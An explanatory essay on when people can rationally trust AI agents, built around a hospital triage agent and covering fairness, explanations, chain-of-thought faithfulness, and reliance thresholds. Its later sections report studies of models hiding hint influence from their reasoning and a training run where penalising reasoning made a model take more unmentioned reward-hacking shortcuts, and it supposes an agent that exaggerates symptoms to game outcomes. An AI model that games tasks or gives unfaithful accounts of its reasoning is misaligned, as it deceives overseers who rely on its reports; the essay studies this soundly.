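D'Cruz and colleagues conclude that forecasting how people will behave is a different task from judging whether they deserve trust. The bank may be able to trust the system's forecast, but GH can't trust the system to judge her character, and people naturally take a refusal as a judgment of their character. The hospital agent could raise the same problem if it gave scarce scanner slots to the patients most likely to turn up. A woman who had missed two appointments because a violent partner kept her at home would go to the back of the queue, and the agent's forecast about her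 might be accurate.

D'Cruz and colleagues propose that a person who can empathise with applicants take part in these decisions. They admit that this has drawbacks, because people empathise more easily with members of their own groups and are often worse at forecasting than algorithms. They cite a study in which a simple rule, using only a defendant's age and past missed court dates, predicted who would fail to return to court better than almost all human judges.

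Their argument works against systems that only forecast, but is less convincing against AI in general. A current language model can read GH's letter and point out that the abuse excuses the missed payments. D'Cruz and colleagues might reply that it still can't take her perspective. But GH wanted a home, and it might be enough for her if the bank's agent recognised the excuse and disregarded the default in every case like hers.

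Somebody would have to decide that a lender should overlook defaults by people in GH's position. If these people default more often than other borrowers, the lender will lose some money and may pass the cost on to its other customers. D'Cruz and colleagues seem right that this is a moral decision, which more repayment data can't settle.

### Whether perceived fairness changes trust

There is some evidence that people trust an agent more if they think it is fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people saw an algorithm as fairer when researchers had built more fairness into it, and seeing it as fairer increased their trust in its decisions. People were more sensitive to fairness when the level of fairness was higher.

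Trusting a system more doesn't always mean relying on it more. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about as much in response to either. The hospital therefore can't use studies of trust alone to predict what its doctors will do with the agent's list.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. They gave the same criminal histories to fictional candidates of each race and sex so that real differences between groups would not affect the results.

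People's decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity when they had the chart than when they decided alone. But decisions made with the chart were only slightly fairer than those made with the recommendation and no chart, so the chart itself may not have helped much.

This is weak evidence about perceived fairness, because Daish and colleagues didn't measure whether people thought the AI was fair. They also generated the bias figures at random, so a chart showing high bias was no reason to reject a particular recommendation. A doctor who learns that the agent misses a quarter of the tumours in one group has a much better reason to change what she does.

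People may also turn to AI because they expect other people to be biased. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 students in Colombia whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students chose an adult most often (35%), followed by an AI system such as ChatGPT (28%). Those who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that such people see AI as more neutral or more competent, but the study didn't measure perceived fairness, so perceived neutrality may not have affected the students' choices.

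Ratings of perceived fairness may reflect something other than how a system treats people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that perceived fairness depends heavily on the field, the task and the stakes. It describes a 2018 experiment in which people saw algorithms' decisions about hiring and work evaluation as less fair than humans' decisions, partly because they found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine. A patient who feels this way about the hospital agent probably won't change her mind if its miss rates become equal.

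Self-interest can even make people trust a system more when it shows less regard for others. Everett and colleagues report that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than ones that protect pedestrians. So if the hospital asks its doctors whether the agent is fair, it should include the doctors whose patients are waiting.

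## Explanation and trustworthiness

The hospital also had the agent print a reason beside each patient's rank. For the patient ranked third, the doctor reads that a shadow on the left lung has grown since the spring. She might hope to learn from this why the agent ranked the patient third, how it ranks patients in general, or why the patient should be third. People call all three explanations, but an agent can give one without the others.

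### Explaining, understanding and justifying

An explanation of one output covers a single event, in this case why the agent put this patient third this morning. Understanding how a system works also covers cases that haven't happened yet. A radiographer who has learned that the agent does badly with blurred images understands something about how it works, even if she can't say why it put anybody third. A justification gives good reasons for a decision, whether or not those reasons influenced it.

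Suppose the agent moved a patient up because a senior consultant's name was on the form. That fully explains the rank but doesn't justify it. Now suppose the shadow really has grown and the patient needs an early scan, but the agent put her near the top because her image came from a portable scanner, which staff use for people too ill to leave the ward. The printed reason then justifies her rank without explaining it. The doctor can find the shadow in the image and have good grounds for scanning this patient early, but still learn almost nothing about how the agent will rank the next one.

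### Whether trustworthiness requires explanation

Many people think that an agent can't deserve trust unless it can explain itself. Their argument might go like this.

1. An agent is trustworthy only if people can be justified in trusting it.
2. People can be justified in trusting it only if they can tell that it makes its decisions for good reasons.
3. They can tell this only if it can explain its decisions.
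4. Therefore an agent is trustworthy only if it can explain its decisions.

The first premise rests on a confusion between deserving trust and being able to show that one deserves it. An excellent agent whose workings nobody understands could, like the victim of Kelp and Simion's joker, deserve trust that people have no good reason to give it. Even if a public institution owes people evidence that the agent deserves trust, the hospital has to supply that evidence, not the agent.

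Alex London disputes the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they were justified because they had good evidence that it did. London thinks medicine is often in this position, and that hospitals choosing AI systems should give more weight to well-tested accuracy than to explainability.

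Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned this thought into a theory, computational reliabilism, which they developed for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. In their view, a person can be justified in believing a system's results without knowing how it reached them, as long as the process reliably gives correct results. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes how Durán and Karin Jongsma use the theory to defend trust in opaque medical AI. They rely on four kinds of evidence, and the last column shows what each might involve for the hospital agent.

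| Evidence | What the hospital might look for |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program does what its engineers designed it to do, and its rankings match how ill patients turned out to be |
| Robustness analysis | A slightly darker image of the same lung gets the same rank |
| History of successes and failures | Earlier versions, and similar systems elsewhere, ranked patients well |
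| Expert knowledge | Radiologists find that its results fit what they know about lungs |

The hospital could collect all of this without the agent explaining a single ranking.

But aspirin makes no choices, and the second premise is more convincing for things that do. An agent, unlike aspirin, can get good results dishonestly. The agent that exaggerates symptoms has an excellent record of getting urgent patients scanned quickly. A good record therefore supports trust in an agent only if it covers the agent's methods as well as its results. The hospital could extend the record by comparing the agent's forms with patients' notes. This would add evidence of the kind computational reliabilists ask for, without requiring an explanation from the agent.

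The third premise fails for a similar reason. If the hospital removes the consultant's name from a form, resubmits it and gets a different rank, it has learned that the name affected the rank.

Demanding explanations as a condition of trust is also somewhat odd. The doctor uses the agent partly because she has no time to go through the scans herself. If she spent two minutes reading and checking the reason for each ranking before acting on it, a list of 60 patients would take two hours, and she would no longer be trusting the list. Trust seems most useful where explanations are missing or too long to read.

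One can reply that the doctor needs explanations to be available only when something looks wrong. This seems sensible, and it is how people usually treat colleagues. But explanation is then a backup for when trust is in doubt, and an agent can deserve trust without providing it first.

### Where a record runs out

Aspirin's effect on people stays the same from year to year, but conditions in a hospital change faster, and an agent's accuracy can change with them. Suppose 100 patients a month have their images taken on a portable scanner, and 90 of them are urgent. An agent that flags all of them as urgent, only because of the scanner, is right 90% of the time. If the hospital then buys more portable scanners and uses them for everyone, so that only 20 in every 100 of these patients are urgent, the same agent is right 20% of the time.

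The system's record did not reveal this fault in advance. A faithful explanation, one that reports what in fact produced the ranking, would have shown that the ranking depended on the scanner while the record was still good. A computational reliabilist could answer that a robustness test would also have found the fault if the hospital had taken images of the same patients on both kinds of scanner. That is true, but somebody would have had to think of running that test, and a hospital can use a faithful explanation to decide which tests to run.

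Explanations also help people contest decisions. Suppose a patient drops to the bottom of the list because his record contains somebody else's clear scan. The agent may be right about 99 patients in 100, but that doesn't help him. He can't point out the mistake unless he learns what the ranking was based on.

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes several levels of openness to challenge. An agent's reason is legible if other people can read it, contestable if it includes what would overturn it, and verifiable if they can check it against what the agent does. For example, "Low priority because the scan was clear" is legible. Adding "on 3 March, and a newer scan showing a shadow would change this" makes it contestable, and a patient who had no scan that day may notice the mistake.

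Lumbroso shows what happens without such reasons using the example of Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways when sentencing people with the same risk score. The state didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess. An econometric study later found the pattern across many cases, as the hospital might by comparing groups of patients. But a defendant who suspected that his own sentence was unfair had no such record to challenge.

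Marchal and colleagues' demand for falsifiability is a further reason to want explanations. Lumbroso suggests meeting it by having the agent record, with every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For example, the agent might book a scan for tonight and record that it would have waited until Friday if the shadow had not grown. The hospital can then give it the same case with an unchanged shadow and see whether it waits. If the agent made the condition up, this test can reveal that, which would not be possible if the agent had given a reason without a condition.

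Lumbroso would score such records by whether a second reader can use them to predict what the agent does when the facts change. The score requires no claim about what goes on inside the agent. It also suits hospitals where agents supervise other agents, because a person at the top of the chain can examine a recorded reason without trusting everyone who passed it on.

An agent that can't explain itself may still deserve trust, but the hospital will find it harder to tell whether it does, especially when conditions change.

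### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An agent that ranked patients alphabetically could explain every ranking briefly and truthfully. A doctor would fully understand how the agent worked but would be right not to trust it.

A convincing reason for one decision doesn't make a system trustworthy either. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical patient who trusts a system because its advice in his case agrees with expert judgement, even though the system has never met proper standards of evaluation and would be dangerous for other patients. The paper compares this system to Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments that were too aggressive.

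Explanations could still protect the doctor if they helped her notice when the agent was wrong. Suppose 80 of its next 100 recommendations are right. Without reasons, she would accept 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, which is 64 right and 16 wrong. If the printed reasons raise both rates to 90%, she accepts 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. She is then more likely to follow the agent, but no better at telling when she shouldn't.

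In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. According to Lumbroso's summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve how well the person and the AI performed together.

In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose ingredients to swap so that a meal would contain less carbohydrate. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, for example, or had to wait for it to appear. These methods reduced overreliance on the AI more than simply showing explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced overreliance most.

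Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI when they make its answers easy to check. For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with an AI's help. People weighed the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stood to gain. An explanation reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze. Offering people more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

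The form of the explanation matters for the same reason. Lumbroso describes a follow-up to Bansal's study in which Chen and colleagues (2023) found that showing people how much each feature had counted in the AI's decision gave them nothing to check and didn't help. Showing them similar examples, which they could compare with the case in front of them, led to better decisions.

Language models have the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency.

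These results suggest that the hospital should judge a printed reason by how well it helps the doctor check the ranking. If the reason is a mark showing where the shadow is, with the spring image alongside, she can check it in seconds. A sentence about a "high-risk pattern" is no easier to check than the ranking itself, and may only make her more confident in the ranking. The participants were mostly not specialists, so a radiologist might get more out of the same explanation, though she might also be busier.

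Explanations don't reliably increase trust either. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people trust interpretable systems more. A hospital should care more about whether doctors catch a system's wrong recommendations than about whether explanations make them trust it.

### Advisers with the right reasons

People may also judge an adviser by whether they share its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated this from whether people share its conclusions. In the study, 121 people in the US and the UK filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. For each dilemma, three AI advisers gave advice, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

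One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers differed as follows.

| Adviser | Advice and reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's values in both | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches only in the decision | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
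| Matches only in the reason | Stay at home, because a friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values for the opposite decision. This is weak evidence that they cared more about reasons than conclusions. If shared reasons were attractive in themselves, people should also have preferred the adviser that matched both their values and their decision to the one that matched only their decision, but the difference between those two was too small to rule out chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to hear an alternative put in terms of things they care about.

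The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that matched only in the reason to the one that matched in both. Many people also refused all three, and sharing someone's reasons evidently wasn't enough to get permission to act for them. Refusals made up 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted on a task, but 38% when it would act on the person's behalf in the same task.

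The study can't show whether reasons help people reject bad advice, because the dilemmas had no correct answers. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person favoured, so some participants may have preferred the other one. In the second part, people had to guess from what they had seen of each adviser earlier how it would handle the new tasks.

Park and colleagues also cite evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If so, a doctor who already thinks a patient needs urgent care may barely read the AI's reason beside the patient's name.

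### Whether the written reason is the real one

When the doctor does read a reason, she learns about the agent from it only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent reached its answer. Agents built on current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there.

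Researchers can test for this by planting something that changes a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed this answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from an answer key someone had accessed without permission. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would acknowledge the hint.

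In 10,276 cases where a hint changed a model's answer, another AI model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had no clear relation to their size.

Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others: the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. The lower rate for opinions is a concern for the hospital, because its agent is more likely to encounter a consultant with a strong opinion than a stolen answer key.

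These rates depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a method that searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The results probably differ because the word search counted any mention of the professor, while the single judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentioned the professor, wrote that it would work out the answer itself, and then reached the professor's answer, the word search would count that as acknowledgement but the judge might not.

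The doctor may see only the final answer, not the written reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used the same questions and models and searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and the answer separately.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
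| In neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, although its reasoning mentioned it 93% of the time. Young hypothesizes that models learn this when training rewards depend only on the final answer, because mentioning a hint there might look suspicious. Word searches are a crude way to detect mentions, and an exam answer doesn't need to list everything behind it. Still, if the hospital keeps only the reasons its agent prints, it may be discarding reasoning that is more informative.

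It is harder to say how often models leave things out of their explanations in ordinary work. These experiments used artificial hints, and researchers knew what to look for, whereas nobody in a hospital knows in advance what might be influencing a ranking.

Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that an agent's reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. Suppose consultants' opinions sway the agent in 10 of every 100 rankings, and it mentions this in its reasoning for 7 of them. It was also swayed in 3 of the other 93, so when the doctor finds no mention of a consultant, the chance that one swayed the ranking drops from 10% to about 3%. If the agent mentioned the influence in only 2 cases, 8 of the remaining 98 would be affected, and the chance would drop only to about 8%. The doctor therefore needs to know how often the agent mentions such influence when it occurs,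 and that rate can change.

### Penalising the explanation

Developers who read in a model's reasoning that it plans to cheat will naturally want to penalise it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

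Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the training run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as an increase in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought its behaviour had improved, when it had become worse and harder to detect.

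Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the mechanism doesn't seem specific to Google, because a model can avoid a penalty for mentioning shortcuts equally well by not taking them or by not mentioning them. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

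Approval can have the same effect as a penalty. Lumbroso warns about text that looks like an explanation but serves to get a listener to agree, and argues that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor, not the task. Suppose the hospital's doctors rate the printed reasons, and the vendor trains the agent on their ratings. If the doctors prefer reasons about shadows to reasons about portable scanners, then after a few rounds of training the reasons may all be about shadows, whatever the agent is responding to.

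Training pressure on an agent's explanations can therefore make them less useful as evidence, even when the aim is to improve the agent's behaviour. If the hospital compares forms with patients' notes and finds that the agent exaggerates symptoms, the vendor can still train it not to exaggerate, without rewarding or penalising its written reasoning.

The printed reasons are more of a problem, because patients and busy doctors need them short and clear, and somebody has to train the agent to write them that way. The hospital could keep the unedited reasoning as a separate record for investigators. This may not fully separate the two, since the same model writes both, and training it to leave things out of the printed reasons might also affect the reasoning.

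### What an explanation is owed for

Explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness, and what it contributes depends on who needs it.

Sometimes a person is owed an explanation for its own sake. Suppose the agent ranks every patient correctly, and a man near the bottom of the list asks why he has to wait. The hospital should tell him, because the decision affects his health and he may know something that isn't in his record. Telling him doesn't make the agent any better at ranking patients. He is owed a justification he can understand, and it should also be faithful, since otherwise he could spend his time contesting a reason that didn't affect his place in the queue.

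A doctor deciding whether to trust an agent wants evidence, and a single explanation matters much less to her than whether the reasons the agent gives predict what it does across many cases, including cases altered to test those reasons. If the agent has a long record under conditions like hers, she may hardly need its reasons. They become more useful to her as her conditions differ more from those in the record, provided the agent hasn't been trained to make its reasons sound good.

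A radiologist who checks the shadow an agent has marked before acting on its recommendation is using the explanation in place of trust. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the agent reached its recommendation, because she can see for herself whether the shadow is there and whether it has grown. But she still depends on the agent not to leave out anything important. If it points her to a shadow on the left lung, she may look less carefully at the right lung.

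## When relying on an artificial agent is rational

A radiologist who checks every shadow the agent marks loses some of the time it could have saved her. Whether she should check them all depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do, and how long checking takes.

### A threshold for relying

Suppose the doctor can either act on the agent's ranking of a patient or rank the patient herself. The hospital scores the results in points and gives ranking by hand a score of zero. If she relies on the agent and it is right, the hospital gains G points, mostly in saved time. If it is wrong, the hospital loses L points, mostly because a sick patient waits too long. When the agent is right with probability p, the expected value of relying on it is

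pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If a correct decision gains 50 points (G) and a mistake loses 950 (L), the agent must be right more than 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% of the time for relying on it to produce a gain on average. One mistake cancels out 19 successes. Relying on an agent that is right 97% of the time gains an average of 20 points per patient, while relying on one that is right 93% of the time loses 20.

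The threshold also depends on the alternative. Suppose nobody is free to rank patients at night, so without the agent the staff would see them in order of arrival, which the hospital scores at −100. Relying on the agent is then better whenever p is above 0.85. A hospital could therefore sensibly rely on the same agent at night but not during the day.

All this takes p as given, although in practice the doctor has to estimate it.

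### When checking pays

The doctor can also rely on the agent and check its work. Let a check cost c points and catch a share d of the agent's errors, and suppose that an error costs nothing if she catches it. Checking then saves (1 − p)dL points on average, so it pays when

(1 − p)dL > c

Suppose a check deducts 10 points and catches 90% of errors. If the agent is right 97% of the time, checking saves 0.03 × 0.9 × 950 = 25.65 points, well over the 10 deducted. At 99%, it saves only 8.55 points, so checking isn't worthwhile. The table gives the average points per patient.

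| How often the agent is right | Rely without checking | Rely and check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −250 | −3.5 | Rank by hand |
| 90% | −50 | 25.5 | Rely and check |
| 97% | 20 | 35.65 | Rely and check |
| 99% | 40 | 38.55 | Rely without checking |

With these numbers, relying on the agent with checks is better than ranking by hand when p is above about 0.72, and checks are no longer worthwhile when p is above about 0.988. It is therefore rational to rely on the agent without checks when both p > L ÷ (G + L), which means the agent is worth using unchecked, and (1 − p)dL < c, which means checking would lose more than it saves. An agent that is right 97% of the time meets only the first condition, so it is rational to rely on it with checks.

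Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how well the doctor does it. After months of correct rankings, she may spend as long on each check as before but catch only 30% of errors. Checking the agent that is 97% accurate then saves 8.55 points but uses 10, so she would do better to check fewer patients and check them properly.

A check is also worthless if it can't change what the doctor does, for instance because she will scan the patient today whatever the ranking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports that language models often overlook this when deciding whether to rely on a partner. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 invented scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, test it, help it or take over. The scenarios stated the probabilities and costs, which let the researchers calculate the best choice. In 32 scenarios no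 test was worth its cost, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and reduced their expected losses by 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the right choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, so the mistake is avoidable. A hospital that has one agent supervise another should still find out whether the supervisor checks too much, though it won't be able to state the probabilities as neatly as Chu and Huang did.

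Checking also tells the doctor something about p, so it can be worth more than the errors it catches today. This gives the doctor reason to check a new agent more often than the formula suggests, and to increase checking again after each update. Chu and Huang include this later benefit by counting costs over the rest of the interaction, not just at the current step.

### Rare, ruinous errors

So far, every error has lost the same number of points. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time, but one error in 100 kills a patient, which the hospital scores as a loss of 100,000 points. The average loss per error rises from 950 to 0.99 × 950 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,940.5. A check now saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,940.5 = 17.5 points, so the doctor should check, even though the agent is as accurate as before. If the hospital scored a death as a loss of a million points, relying on the agent without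 checks would lose about 60 points per patient and be worse than ranking by hand.

The agent's record may not show that it can make this kind of error. The error happens once in 10,000 rankings, so a hospital that has used the agent for 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of never having seen it.

The doctor doesn't need to check every patient, though, if she knows which ones are at risk from a fatal error. Suppose the fatal errors only affect patients with chest pain, who make up 5% of the list. Then one in 500 rankings in this group is fatal, and since a death is scored at 100,000 points, each check in the group saves at least 180 points. A check on any other patient still saves less than 10. She should therefore check the patients with chest pain and leave the rest to the agent.

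This assumes that checks catch fatal errors as often as ordinary ones. If they don't, the hospital may have to limit what the agent can do, for example by barring it from moving a patient with chest pain down the list.

### Trusting an agent to keep a contract

A probability of success means little until success is defined. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, meaning an explicit or implicit statement of what it will do in a given context. A system is trustworthy with regard to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

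They suggest that items on the European requirement list can each specify a contract. For the hospital agent, "find collapsed lungs" and "never cancel a booking without asking" would be separate contracts, each with its own p, and the doctor could rationally rely on the agent to keep one but not the other. Because trust requires vulnerability, asking people whether they trust an AI's answer doesn't measure trust if they already know the answer or lose nothing when the AI is wrong.

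Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, developers with large budgets tend to produce both good models and attractive interfaces, so a doctor who trusts an agent because of its interface will often be trusting a good agent. But she would trust it just as much if the vendor made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, so her trust is unwarranted even if the agent never fails. Warranted trust differs from justified or well-grounded trust because it depends on whether the trust would change if the agent did.

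A doctor's patients do equally well with a good agent whatever her reasons for trusting it. Her reasons still matter, *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues, because a person who trusts a good system for a bad reason, such as convenience, is likely to trust bad systems for the same reason.

To test trust against this definition, researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted.

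Trust can pass this test and still be too high. Suppose the agent's accuracy falls from 97% to 87%, and the doctor's estimate of it falls from 100% to 90%. Her trust follows the agent's performance perfectly, but while she thought the agent was always right, she skipped checks that would have taken 10 points and saved 25.65. For her reliance to be rational, her trust must have both the right cause and the right level.

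### Trust as economy in monitoring

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, rather than as reliance plus an extra element. On this "pragmatic" account, which builds on work by Mariarosaria Taddeo and by Loi and colleagues, people trust a system more if they devote fewer resources to monitoring it or are more confident that it will succeed.

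Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. But before each decision, Bob reads the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and consults a special interface that he had an engineer build. He gets the same results as his colleagues with far more effort, so he trusts the system less than they do.

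Ferrario thinks people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, meaning that they follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. They also expect it to be efficient, unlike Bob's, and calibrated, meaning that the system's actual capabilities cause the reliance. A trustworthy system is then one whose capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with little monitoring. Ferrario and Loi (2022) earlier applied this idea of "trust as anti-monitoring" to medical AI. They connected the justification for believing that a system is trustworthy with the need to monitor it in use.

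The earlier calculation gives the loss from trusting an agent too little or too much. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a doctor who checks all 60 patients on her list loses 1.45 points per patient, or 87 in total. If it is right 97% of the time, a doctor who checks nobody loses 15.65 points per patient, or 939 in total. The second doctor makes the larger mistake, although she trusts the agent more in Ferrario's sense.

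People also monitor more when monitoring takes less effort, which is a difficulty for the account. Suppose the vendor adds a button that shows the old and new scans side by side, and the effort of a check falls from 10 points to 5. Checking the 99% agent is now worth the effort, so a rational doctor who never used to check it starts checking it every time. Measured by monitoring alone, her trust has fallen, even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

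Ferrario could point to confidence, the account's other ingredient. Bob's hospital makes him carry out certain checks whatever he thinks, but Ferrario says Bob's trust can still grow as he becomes more confident. That seems right, but if we need confidence to tell that the doctor's trust hasn't fallen, then monitoring is better seen as evidence of trust than as a measure of it.

### Letting the agent decide

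Trust can also be measured by whose judgement a person would rather act on. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to give the expert "power of attorney". This means that, for any decision, the person expects to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities as by using her own.

They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the person's opinions, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

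the person's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

For example, if the doctor learned that the agent put the chance of a collapsed lung at 80% or more, she would put it at 80% or more too.

Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient's lung has collapsed and that it hasn't. She knows the agent will be 90% confident of a collapse if there is one, and 80% confident of no collapse if there isn't. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If she decides for herself, her expected score is 0. If she goes with the answer the agent thinks more likely, she will be right in either case and score 1, so she should let it decide. But if the agent were 80% confident of whichever answer was false, letting it decide would score −1. Dorst and colleagues point out that a popular rival principle would count her as deferring even to that agent.

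You can defer to an expert in this sense and still adjust her stated confidence. The blog post *local trust*, about the same research, gives the example of Alice, a slightly overconfident weather forecaster. Without her forecast, you would put the chance of rain at 40%. When she says 75%, you should put it at 70%. When you know only that she said at least 75%, you should put it at 75%, because that includes the times she says 100%, when she is always right.

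To see why you should still let her decide, suppose she forecasts a 75% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 35 of them. On another 10 days she forecasts 100%, and it rains on all of them. Each day someone offers a bet that wins 28 points if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't.

| Who decides | Bets taken | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| You, without the forecast | None | 0 |
| Alice | All 60 days | 10 × 28 − 50 × 2 = 180 |
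| You, after correcting her forecast | The 10 days at 100% | 280 |

Alice does better than you do alone, but you do better still if you hear her forecast and correct it. *Deference to AI* (2025) likewise defends a "total evidence" account of deferring to AI, on which you weigh an AI's opinion with your other evidence instead of letting it replace that evidence. Weighing takes time, though. If that time lost you 2 points a day, correcting Alice's forecasts on those 60 days would lose you 120 points and gain you 100, so you would do better to let her decide.

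Total Trust can be limited to particular subjects. The doctor can trust the agent's opinion on whether a lung has collapsed without trusting its opinion on who should get the last scanner slot. Dorst and colleagues prove that if she trusts its estimate of a quantity in this way, she must expect that estimate to be more accurate than her own on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

This account is incomplete for agents that act. The doctor is supposed to combine the expert's probabilities with her own goals, but an acting agent chooses by whatever goals its training gave it. The agent that exaggerates symptoms may estimate every patient's risk better than she does. In that case, she should use its estimates but not let it make decisions for her.

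### Appropriate reliance

Engineers faced similar questions about autopilots and other automation long before language models. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which Ferrario quotes, says that trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to neglect a useful one.

Researchers now usually judge reliance one decision at a time. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system's correct answers and uses her own judgement when the system is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

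These terms describe outcomes, which the doctor can't know when she decides. If she follows an agent that is right 99% of the time and never checks it, she will follow a wrong ranking for about one in 100 patients. Each of those is a case of overreliance, but her policy is still rational because, given the costs in the table, preventing these cases would cost her more than allowing them. Finding some overreliance in a study therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone made a bad decision.

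To rely on the agent appropriately, the doctor needs to know when it is likely to be right, and she can't learn this from its average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues compare two systems that are each right half the time. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often on certain kinds of case, and its user can learn which kinds. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it handles well from those it handles badly.

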